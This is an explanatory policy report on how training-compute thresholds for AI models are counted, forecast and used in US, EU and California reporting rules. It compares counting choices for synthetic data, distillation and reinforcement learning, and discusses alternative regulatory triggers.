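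#### Stages and synthetic data

A provider should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training and fine-tuning. The European Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as development of one model. In the EU, the developer whose position under the Commerce rule was unclear would therefore add its 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations of pre-training to its 0.4 × 10²⁶ of later reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁶.

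Providers can leave out the compute used to test a finished model, since testing does not improve it. They can also leave out experiments that helped only by teaching people something, such as a more efficient training technique.

If synthetic data, meaning training material produced by an AI model, is not publicly accessible, the provider counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for material it discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without the rest. If the synthetic data is public, the provider does not count the forward passes that produced it, because the data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

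This distinction is practical, but oddly, it means a provider can lower a model's compute total by publishing the training data. Suppose a provider uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations to generate a private data set and 8 × 10²⁴ to train a model on it. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. If the provider published the data set, the total would drop to 8 × 10²⁴, although the model would be the same. Few companies would give away valuable data just to avoid a notification, but some publish data sets for other reasons.

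The guidelines count compute more narrowly when determining whether a model is "general-purpose". A model that generates language, or images or video from text, is presumptively general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts toward this threshold. This excludes compute used to generate synthetic data, which does count toward the threshold for systemic risk.

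#### Modified models

As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This rule deals with the fine-tuning problem that the FRONTIER Act leaves open. If company A trained a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, company B can use up to 5 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it without becoming a provider. A small firm that uses 10²³ is far below that limit.

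If Company B neither knows nor can estimate how much compute A used, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if A's model poses systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. A company that modifies a very large model without knowing its training compute therefore faces a much stricter limit than one that does know.

The one-third rule still leaves a gap just above the threshold:

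| Original model | Modification by another company | Combined total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ (22%) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Neither company has to notify |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ (44%) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | The modifier has to notify |

In the upper row, the original model was below the threshold and the modification was too small to make the modifier a new provider. In the lower row, the modifier is a provider and has to include the compute used to produce the weights it started from. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, so it could address the case in the upper row if it found out about it.

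### Choices that change the total

With good records, either calculation can easily distinguish a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations from one of 3 × 10²⁶. Close to a threshold, whether a run exceeds it often depends on what the rule counts, which more careful arithmetic cannot resolve. The main published proposals agree on some of these choices but not others.

| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
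|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned branches | Left out if they only taught people something | Left out | Left out |
| Parameters not in use for a token | Left out, because only operations performed count | Left out | No specific rule |
| Training of a separate "teacher" model | Left out | Left out, unless the two models train each other | No specific rule |
| Privately generated training text | Counted, with discarded samples | Left out if other models could reuse it | No specific rule |
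| Existing models built into a new one | Added together | Largest one only, for a mixture of experts | Added together if further trained as one model |
| Tolerance | Estimate accurate to within 30% | Minor items below 20% of the total need no detailed tracking | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% |

#### Text generated during reinforcement learning

The trial answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning require only forward passes, at 2 operations per parameter per token, whereas training on them costs 6. The 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning in the earlier example could break down like this:

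- The model writes 9 × 10¹² tokens of trial answers, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations.
- The developer trains it on 2 × 10¹² of those tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴.

The model's total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ if both parts count, but 9.6 × 10²⁵ if only the training counts, which puts the model below the US threshold.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate trial answers counts along with the compute used to learn from them, since the answers are private and contribute to the model's abilities. Erben and colleagues also count both, arguing that the answers depend on the current state of the model and would be of little use for training another one. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a rule that counted only the learning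 would miss more than 99% of the compute.

Another provision in Erben and colleagues' proposal works against this one. Developers would not have to track minor operations in detail if these totaled less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asked about them. Reinforcement learning is 14% of the total in the example, so the developer could leave it out and report 9 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues defend the allowance by pointing out that compute thresholds distinguish models by factors of ten. This is reasonable for most models, but a company has the strongest reason to use the allowance when its model is just above the threshold.

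Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute (14% in the largest case they knew of among big models) and they thought it impractical to recalculate the total after every fine-tuning. The facts behind that advice have changed. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on synthetic data, distillation and training for reasoning, all of which can use a lot of compute. The 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, which Heim co-wrote, includes post-training in its definition.

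#### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The compute has three parts: training the teacher, running the teacher on the student's training data, and training the student. The total depends heavily on which of these count. Suppose the teacher has 10¹² parameters and took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The student has 5 × 10¹⁰ parameters and is trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens, and the teacher processes each token once to produce the next-token probabilities that the student is trained to match.

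| What the rule counts | Student's total |
|---|---|
| Only the student's own training | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the teacher's forward passes | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Also the teacher's own training | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

The student is below both the EU and US thresholds on the narrowest count, above only the EU threshold on the middle one, and above both on the widest. Erben and colleagues would use the middle count when the teacher guides the student directly in this way. The Commission's general rule also supports the middle count, although its guidelines mention only the teacher's training, which they exclude from the count.

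A good reason to exclude the teacher's training is that one teacher can produce many students, and the same 2 × 10²⁶ operations would appear in every student's total. But the student may inherit much of the teacher's ability, so its own total may be a poor measure of what it can do. Counting the teacher's forward passes does not really solve this problem, because the compute they use depends on the teacher's size and the amount of data, not on how much the student learns.

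If the teacher only generates text for the student to train on later, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the text is public. Erben and colleagues, by contrast, would exclude this compute because other models could use the same text. They also worry that counting it would treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. However, they acknowledge that the recitals of the AI Act, which explain the law's purpose, expressly list synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

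#### Combined models and abandoned work

Developers can also build a new model by combining existing ones. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ operations, into a single mixture of experts. They would count only the compute of the largest component, 10²⁵ operations, because combining models may not create new abilities. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer would add up the compute of all ten, for a total of 10²⁶ operations. The Frontier Model Forum would also add them up if the developer trained the combination further as one model. Erben and colleagues admit that a company could use their approach to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of companies doing this.

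Abandoned work is less controversial, since all three proposals exclude a failed version of a model that contributed nothing to the final one. If a developer trains a model for 40 days, finds a fault and resumes from a copy saved on day 30, the first 30 days count because the final model builds on them, but the ten discarded days do not. A hardware estimate would include those ten days unless the developer subtracted them, so a regulator would want records of when the developer went back to the saved copy.

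### Estimates from outside the company

Outside researchers use the same two formulas with less information. When a developer publishes a model's parameter count and training data size, anyone can apply the architecture method. When it publishes neither, researchers look for reports of how many chips it used and assume typical values for the other inputs. The European Commission made similar estimates for eight unnamed models to justify the threshold of 10²³ operations in its guidelines. For an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, it assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at about 10²³. At 45% utilisation, the estimate would have been 9.7 × 10²², just below the threshold.

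Cluster size alone leads to a very rough estimate. Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B and cite a report that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for GPT-4. They also say that leading training runs usually last two to four months. Combining those figures with utilisation of 20% to 60%, and treating a month as 30 days, produces these ranges:

| Model | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
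|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4 | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 × 10²⁵ |

Because Meta published Llama's design, the rough estimate can be checked against a detailed calculation. That calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, which is well inside the estimated range. But the highest estimate for each model is six times the lowest. GPT-4's range spans the EU threshold, so an outsider who knew only the number of chips could not have told a regulator whether the model was above it.

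Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, has 23 estimates for which both methods are available. The results differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Even when the methods agree, both could be wrong if the published information about a model is wrong or leaves out a stage of training.

Erben and colleagues suggest that companies report both figures and that regulators use an average for the legal test. Their main text uses the geometric mean, but their annex uses the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. For estimates of 8.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.19 × 10²⁶, which differ by the typical factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10²⁶ and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10²⁵. A regulator adopting the proposal would have to choose one of the two means.

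If a company discloses neither its chips nor its model's design, researchers can still test the finished model and use scaling laws to estimate roughly how much compute its performance required. Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that do unusually well for their reported compute. The company may have left some training out of its report, but a better algorithm or distillation could also explain the result, and researchers could not tell which from the test scores alone.

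## Which models a compute threshold catches

By mid-2025, developers had publicly disclosed 33 models that probably met the EU threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, according to a list kept by Epoch AI. Twelve organisations built them, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, the Chinese companies ByteDance and Huawei, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two models on the list have estimates above the US threshold of 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put at least 324 models above the lower threshold of 10²³, which the European Commission uses when it presumes that a model is general-purpose.

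These counts are uncertain. Epoch rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative, and it gives no figure for eight models. It also names 22 models that it believes are below 10²⁵ but cannot confidently rule out. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, so a developer using the Commission's 30% margin could in good faith have estimated a figure below the threshold.

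The list omits unannounced models, including any that a company trains only for its own use. It also counts a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one entry. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models, though probably not many more companies.

The largest training runs have grown since Grok-3. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and informal estimates for the leading models of 2026 are around 10²⁷.

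### Forecasts

Two forecasts from spring 2025 extend the counts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start with the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for 2027 and 2028. They assume the largest run of each year takes between 5% and 50% of this training compute. They divide the total among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90%. The simulation then draws models at random until it has used up the compute for each size, and repeats this 1,000 times.

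The result depends strongly on the largest run's share of compute, since a 50% share allows only two models of that size, while a 5% share allows twenty.

Epoch's forecast starts with the largest training run, projecting how much a developer will spend on the cluster, how much computing speed each dollar will buy and how long the run will last. It then estimates how many notable models will appear each year and how far their training compute will fall below that of the largest run.

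| End of year | Above 10²⁵: Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶: Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶: Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | No figure |

The first number in each cell is the median. Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% prediction intervals, while Epoch's range for 2026 runs from a scenario where investment stalls to one where it booms. Epoch expects about 235 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2030, or 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms.

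Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every observed count fell inside the predicted range. This is weak support because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their figure for the end of 2024 is a slightly better test. The method gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and Epoch had found 24, although they had used the actual size of that year's largest model as an input.

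Only the first months of the forecasts can be checked against Epoch's list, because its newest entries date from mid-2025. The number of models above 10²⁵ rose from 24 to 33 in about half a year. At that pace it would have reached 42 by the end of 2025, close to the median forecast of 45. The list had two models above 10²⁶, which was also compatible with the forecast of three to eleven by the end of the year. An older projection by Epoch AI was slightly early. It predicted that the top models would pass 10²⁶ in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year, but the first to do so, Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

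The evidence for 2026 is indirect. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. One of the two growth estimates behind Kumar and Manning's forecast assumed that the world's stock of usable chips would grow 2.25-fold and the share of it used for AI would grow 1.5-fold, for combined growth of 3.4-fold. If the stock is growing 2.5-fold, combined growth is 3.75-fold, still a little below the 4.1-fold they used. Their median for late 2026 may therefore be somewhat high, but this evidence doesn't suggest a large error.

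A chip shortage could also have limited how many models crossed the threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the growth of pre-training runs paused because companies ran out of chips and researchers found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. An Epoch researcher told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips.

The two forecasts agree fairly well for 2026, but both rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so they share any bias in it. The most likely bias is an undercount, because the database includes a model only if it is, for instance, widely used, highly cited or expensive to train. This matters little for the largest models, but Epoch warns that at 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the largest run, the true number of models could be four or more times its projection.

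A regulator's workload depends more on the number of new models each year than on the running total, which still includes old models such as GPT-4. Subtracting one year's median from the next gives roughly 17 new models above 10²⁶ in 2026 and 34 in 2028. A small office could examine 17 models a year with some care. At 10²⁵, the figures are 32 and 48.

### How closely ability follows compute

A short list is useful only if it contains the right models. A compute threshold can be applied early and is easy to calculate. Heim and Koessler argue that it is also hard to dodge, because a developer who keeps the same design and training method but cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model.

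Epoch AI's list offers a rough test of the link between compute and ability. Where a developer had published too little to calculate a model's compute directly, Epoch estimated it from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. To check this method, Epoch applied it to models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the calculation in turn. The predictions were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.

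| Model | Actual training compute | Compute implied by its scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

An error of this size matters a good deal near a threshold, though hardly at all when comparing models a hundredfold apart in compute. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is below 10²⁵ FLOP by compute but above it when its compute is estimated from performance. The real scatter is probably wider than the test suggests, because Epoch's reference models were all at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

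Danger is harder to infer from ability. The benchmarks in the exercise mostly measure academic knowledge and problem-solving, and a model's score on a science exam is only weak evidence of whether it can help someone attack a power grid. The harm a model does also depends on who can use it, what safeguards it has and how well the targets defend themselves, and the data include none of these. The correlation justifies asking questions about the models trained with the most compute, since the most capable ones are likely to be among them. But it doesn't show that a particular model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is dangerous or that one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ is safe.

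The correlation also comes from developers who mostly had no legal reason to limit their compute. Once crossing a threshold brings burdens, a company just below it has a reason to improve its models in ways that don't add to the compute total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites four such techniques from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an already trained model, and using more compute when the model answers. Whether the first three count toward a threshold depends on its counting rules, but no current threshold counts the last.

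#### Falling compute for the same ability

According to Ansari's summary, Sara Hooker objected to compute thresholds in 2024 on three grounds: more compute does not always mean more risk, the relationship between the two changes over time, and thresholds do not account for abilities that come from how people use a model.

Evidence since 2024 mostly supports Hooker on the change over time. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning the ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, keeps improving, though the rate is uncertain. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. If an ability took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a developer could reach it by December 2026 with about 1.6 × 10²⁵ at the slower rate or about 6 × 10²³ at the faster one. The slower rate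 would put the developer below the US threshold, and the faster rate would put it below the EU's as well.

Progress also sped up more than training compute alone can explain. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined and attributed it to reasoning models.

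The threshold still catches the leading models. Their compute grows about as fast as even the highest estimate of efficiency gains, so they remain far above a fixed threshold. Epoch lists OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP because OpenAI likely built them on a large base model. The threshold misses models that reach the same abilities a year or two later with less compute.

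A compute threshold still works fairly well if the government wants to know, as Commerce did in 2024, how many US companies can build the strongest models. It works less well if the concern is misuse by hostile groups, because a model can be good enough for them without being the best in the world, and the compute needed to build such a model falls every year.

#### Capable models below the threshold

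Epoch judges that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were likely trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. A rule that applied that threshold to each model separately would miss all three. In practice, a regulator would already be tracking OpenAI because of its larger models, and could ask about the smaller ones too. This is a better defence of the filter than the usual argument that it only determines who gets a closer look, but it assumes that companies that make capable small models also make large ones.

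That is often but not always true. Neither DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 reasoning model, nor Alibaba has a model among Epoch's 33. A US reporting rule would not have applied to either company anyway. A US start-up that worked the same way would be under US jurisdiction, but a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ would not require it to report.

In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a controlled test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Working on its own, the model built attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users and working out which flaws they fixed. The test shows that serious hacking ability is now available outside the handful of companies that a US threshold was designed to cover. However, the report does not give the model's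 training compute, so it is not evidence that a threshold would have missed GLM 5.3.

### Computing at the time of use

A model also uses compute each time it answers, a process called inference. At 2 operations per parameter per token, a model that uses 10¹¹ parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If the user lets it work through 10 million tokens, trying many approaches and checking them, it needs 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, ten thousand times as many. The extra compute may let the model solve a problem it would otherwise have failed, but it does not change the model's training compute.

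Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers straight away might require only 10²⁴ in one that compensates with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the true ratio surely varies by task. Extra attempts help most when it is easy to tell which one succeeded. This is often the case for software attacks, because an exploit either works or doesn't. It is usually harder to tell whether a weapon design would succeed, because someone must build the weapon and test it in a laboratory.

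Falling prices make the problem worse. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If prices for the Firefox attacks followed that trend, an attack that cost $1,000 in late 2026 would cost about $1 to $110 a year later.

The EU already counts inference towards its threshold when it produces non-public training data, but counting ordinary use as well would work badly. A chatbot with a billion users would soon pass any threshold by answering everyday questions, while a model that one intelligence service ran intensively on a single target might never reach it. The developer also cannot know the figure in advance, since it depends on how much customers use the model, and nobody can know it if the weights are public.

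Ansari looks instead at ways to monitor or restrict models in use. Of 20 such methods, 15 rely on technology that a major provider already runs commercially. But Ansari judges none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

### Other possible triggers

The alternatives to a fixed compute threshold differ mainly in when they can be measured and whether a company can tell if it meets them.

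| Trigger | Earliest point at which it is known | Can a company tell on its own whether it qualifies? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of compute | Before training, as an estimate | Yes |
| Compute relative to the largest run | Before training | Only if the regulator publishes the current figure |
| Rank among the largest runs | When all rivals' figures are available | No |
| Compute adjusted for efficiency | Before training, very roughly | Only with an official conversion rate |
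| Company spending | When the accounts are ready | Yes |
| Tested ability | After at least part of the training | Only if it knows the test and the pass mark |
| Number of users | After release | Yes, unless others host the model |
| Share of research done by AI | While the research is going on | Yes, once there is an agreed definition |

#### Thresholds that move

Kumar and Manning tested a threshold tied to the largest model so far. For instance, the regulator could record the training compute of the largest model every three months and cover any new model within a factor of ten of it. They expect this to catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with 90% ranges that run from 6 to 35. A narrower band, within about a factor of three, would catch 6 to 8 a year.

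If the largest run in late 2026 is about 10²⁷ operations, the factor-of-ten rule gives a threshold of 10²⁶, the same as the fixed one. If the largest run then grows fivefold in a year, the moving threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and the developer of a new model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would not have to report it. That model would probably be more capable than many that had qualified the year before. A moving threshold therefore keeps the regulator's workload steady and identifies the leading developers, but it does not reliably identify models that could help someone build a weapon.

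A threshold tied to the largest training run also makes every company's reporting duty depend on how much compute that run used, which leading developers rarely publish. If the regulator believed the largest run used 2 × 10²⁷ operations when it really used 10²⁷, it would set the threshold twice as high as intended.

This difficulty is greater for a threshold based on rank. Epoch AI's research database, according to its documentation, classes a model as "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. A regulator using this definition would need figures from companies whose models fall outside the top ten to determine which models were in it. It would first have to set a fixed, lower threshold for reporting, and could then use rank to decide which reports to examine closely.

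#### Adjusting for efficiency

"Effective compute" multiplies the operations in a run by the efficiency gained since a reference date. A run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations with algorithms three times as efficient as the reference would count as 1.2 × 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk than plain compute but much harder to measure, because estimates of efficiency gains vary widely. After two years, a run of 10²⁵ operations would count as about 3 × 10²⁵ if efficiency grew 1.8-fold a year, but about 2.8 × 10²⁶ if it grew 5.3-fold a year, so the choice of estimate would decide whether the developer had to report.

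Lowering a fixed threshold from time to time would achieve much the same result with less argument over individual models. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models at a certain compute level pose little risk, and cheaper computing brings smaller companies above the threshold. Because the threshold may need to move in either direction, reviewing it regularly makes more sense than changing it automatically by formula.

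#### Spending, users and tests

One practical advantage of a spending test like the one in the FRONTIER Act is that companies already keep accounts and auditors already check them. Such a test can also catch a developer that spreads its work over many moderate-sized training runs. But it identifies a company rather than a model, so the regulator still has to find out which of the company's projects matter.

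The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed a way to measure a model's "reach", based on how many people use it, as one criterion for systemic risk. The measure suits harms that grow with use, such as bias in a popular chatbot, but it has little value for national security, where a few users may be enough to cause harm.

The classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 relies on capability tests, which can come very late. Researchers got the GLM 5.3 result by testing a model that anybody could already download. Heim and Koessler's combination of an early compute filter and later tests still makes sense, but it also needs a way to cover models below the compute threshold, such as a power to test any model that does unusually well on public benchmarks.

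#### How much of the research AI does

All the triggers so far concern a finished model, a planned one or the company behind it, but some recent proposals focus on the research that leads to the model. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also calls for more transparency about automated research. It suggests that governments that ever need to slow AI development should first define thresholds at which such automation is likely to pose severe risks.

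A threshold on single runs catches almost no experimental work. A company could carry out 10,000 experiments of 10²² operations each, for a total of 10²⁶, without any one run coming near a threshold. The Commission's guidelines also leave out such experiments, even though efficiency gains come from them. If AI systems run more of these experiments and find improvements faster, a fixed compute threshold will go out of date sooner.

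Deciding what to measure is difficult because companies define self-improving AI differently. Some include any contribution by AI to a new model, while others require the AI to work without people. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leads" here means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. A higher percentage from another company might therefore describe less automation.

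Measuring the effect on the speed of research is harder still. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that most tests of AI research skill have no human results for comparison, or only results from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours, and often use problems much simpler than those at leading laboratories. Staff estimates of how much AI multiplies their productivity range from about twofold in METR's own work to about fourfold in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model. Both organisations urge caution about these figures.

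*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that laboratories do not systematically report: the share of research that AI has automated, the compute used for AI-directed experiments, and how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI produced. The compute figure would be the easiest to audit. The software that assigns jobs to chips already records how long each job runs and on how many machines, so a company would mainly have to label the jobs that an AI system started. An inspector could check the hours against these records but would have to trust the company's labels.

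## How reporting on training runs has worked in practice

The United States, the European Union and California have each required developers of large models to report to the authorities. The US did so through a single survey in January 2024. Developers have had to notify the European Commission since August 2025, and California's law has applied since January 2026. The reports are confidential, so the public record consists mostly of officials' statements and the few documents that developers have to publish.

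### The US survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls and its surveys of defence suppliers, issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. This was two days before the department's 90-day deadline under Executive Order 14110. According to the Federal Register notice of the later proposed rule, the survey went to companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The notice doesn't name the companies, give their number or explain how the Bureau identified them. The Bureau could send the survey only to companies it already knew about, so the survey could not uncover unknown developers.

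According to the notice, the questions covered the topics in section 4.2(a) of the order, such as training plans and red-team results. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the survey at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford University. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) says the aim was to learn about some of AI companies' most sensitive projects.

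The test results would have been hard to compare. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had committed to certain categories of safety test, but that there was no common standard for running them. If one company reported that its model gave no useful help with weapons and another reported that its model gave some, the difference might have come from the tests rather than the models.

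Almost nothing about the survey answers is public. The closest thing to a published result is Commerce's September 2024 estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is surprisingly wide for an estimate made more than seven months after a mandatory survey. Commerce may have known the exact number and given a range to protect confidential answers, or it may have been unsure which clusters counted, since neither the order nor the draft rule specified the number format for measuring their speed. Commerce also said that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but it cited a public list from Epoch AI, not its own survey. The published estimate therefore does not show what the survey added to publicly available information.

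Epoch's later data suggest there was little to find in early 2024. xAI's Grok-3, the first model known to exceed 10²⁶ operations, came out a month after the order ended. Much of its training probably happened while the order was in force, but the rule requiring quarterly notifications was still a draft, so xAI had none to file. The United States has never had standing federal reporting on a training run known to exceed its threshold.

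The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, commented on the draft in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. It called quarterly reports a good first step but warned that such snapshots have limited use without more context about a company's safety practices. The objection applies even more strongly to the survey, which was a single snapshot.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allows standing reports

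The government based the survey and the proposed rule on section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. This section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The president may use these powers as far as "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. They expressly cover studies of whether US industry can support the national defence.

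Commerce linked AI models to defence by citing the military's use of them, and noted that the Act treats the international competitiveness of US industry as relevant to defence. Because the field changes so fast, it concluded that it needed an "ongoing assessment" rather than a single study.

Critics of the order objected that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defence, not to supervise a civilian technology. The wording of section 705 gives them some support, because it refers to studies, and a study normally has a defined subject and an end. In another survey under the same section, the Bureau of Industry and Security set out to learn how far US industries such as telecommunications, cars and medical devices relied on older types of chip from Chinese companies. That survey followed up on the findings of a particular report to Congress, whereas the AI rule set up reporting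 with no end date.

A company could also have challenged the rule's stated purpose. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". That is a normal aim for a product-safety regulator, but it isn't obviously a matter of defence supply, so the company could have quoted Buchanan to argue that the defence rationale was a pretext.

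The government had a good answer about duration, because a power to require reports and record-keeping "by regulation" seems to cover more than one-off questionnaires. It also had a fair answer about purpose, at least for tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or software attacks, because such abilities bear directly on defence. The survey was still legally safer than the quarterly reports, since it looked much more like the industry studies that section 705 mentions.

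No court decided the question before the order ended in January 2025. Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change section 705, so a later president could order a new survey as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. Commerce had intended the first survey as a baseline, after which companies that had answered it would have had to report only additions and changes. Without the rule requiring those updates, the baseline describes the industry as it was in early 2024.

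### Notifications under the EU AI Act

The EU duty applies to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes this threshold as "currently under review".

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they usually know they will meet the condition before they do. If a provider decides on 1 March to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and starts the run on 1 May, its notification is due by 15 March, more than six weeks before training begins. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* confirms that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that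 enforces these rules, may expect notice before training is complete. But only the provider's planning records show when it knew, so outsiders can't tell from a model's release date whether the notification was late.

#### Rebutting the presumption

The provider can attach an argument that its model should, as an exception, not count as posing systemic risk. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers* describes two ways to do this. The provider can present evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or accept that it has them and show that it still poses no systemic risk.

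For example, a developer might use 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations on an inefficient design and end up with a model no better than others trained with a tenth as much. Its test scores would support the first argument. If the Commission is not persuaded, the provider remains subject to the extra duties. The provider has to notify first, so the Commission learns about the model even if it accepts the argument. A company that considers its model harmless also has less excuse for not reporting it, because it has a lawful way to make that case.

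The Commission can designate a model that nobody has reported to it, including after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and has to give new reasons.

#### The missing list

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or disclosed how many notifications, rebuttals or designations there have been. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it says only that the AI Office has received information and held technical compliance dialogues with providers since August 2025.

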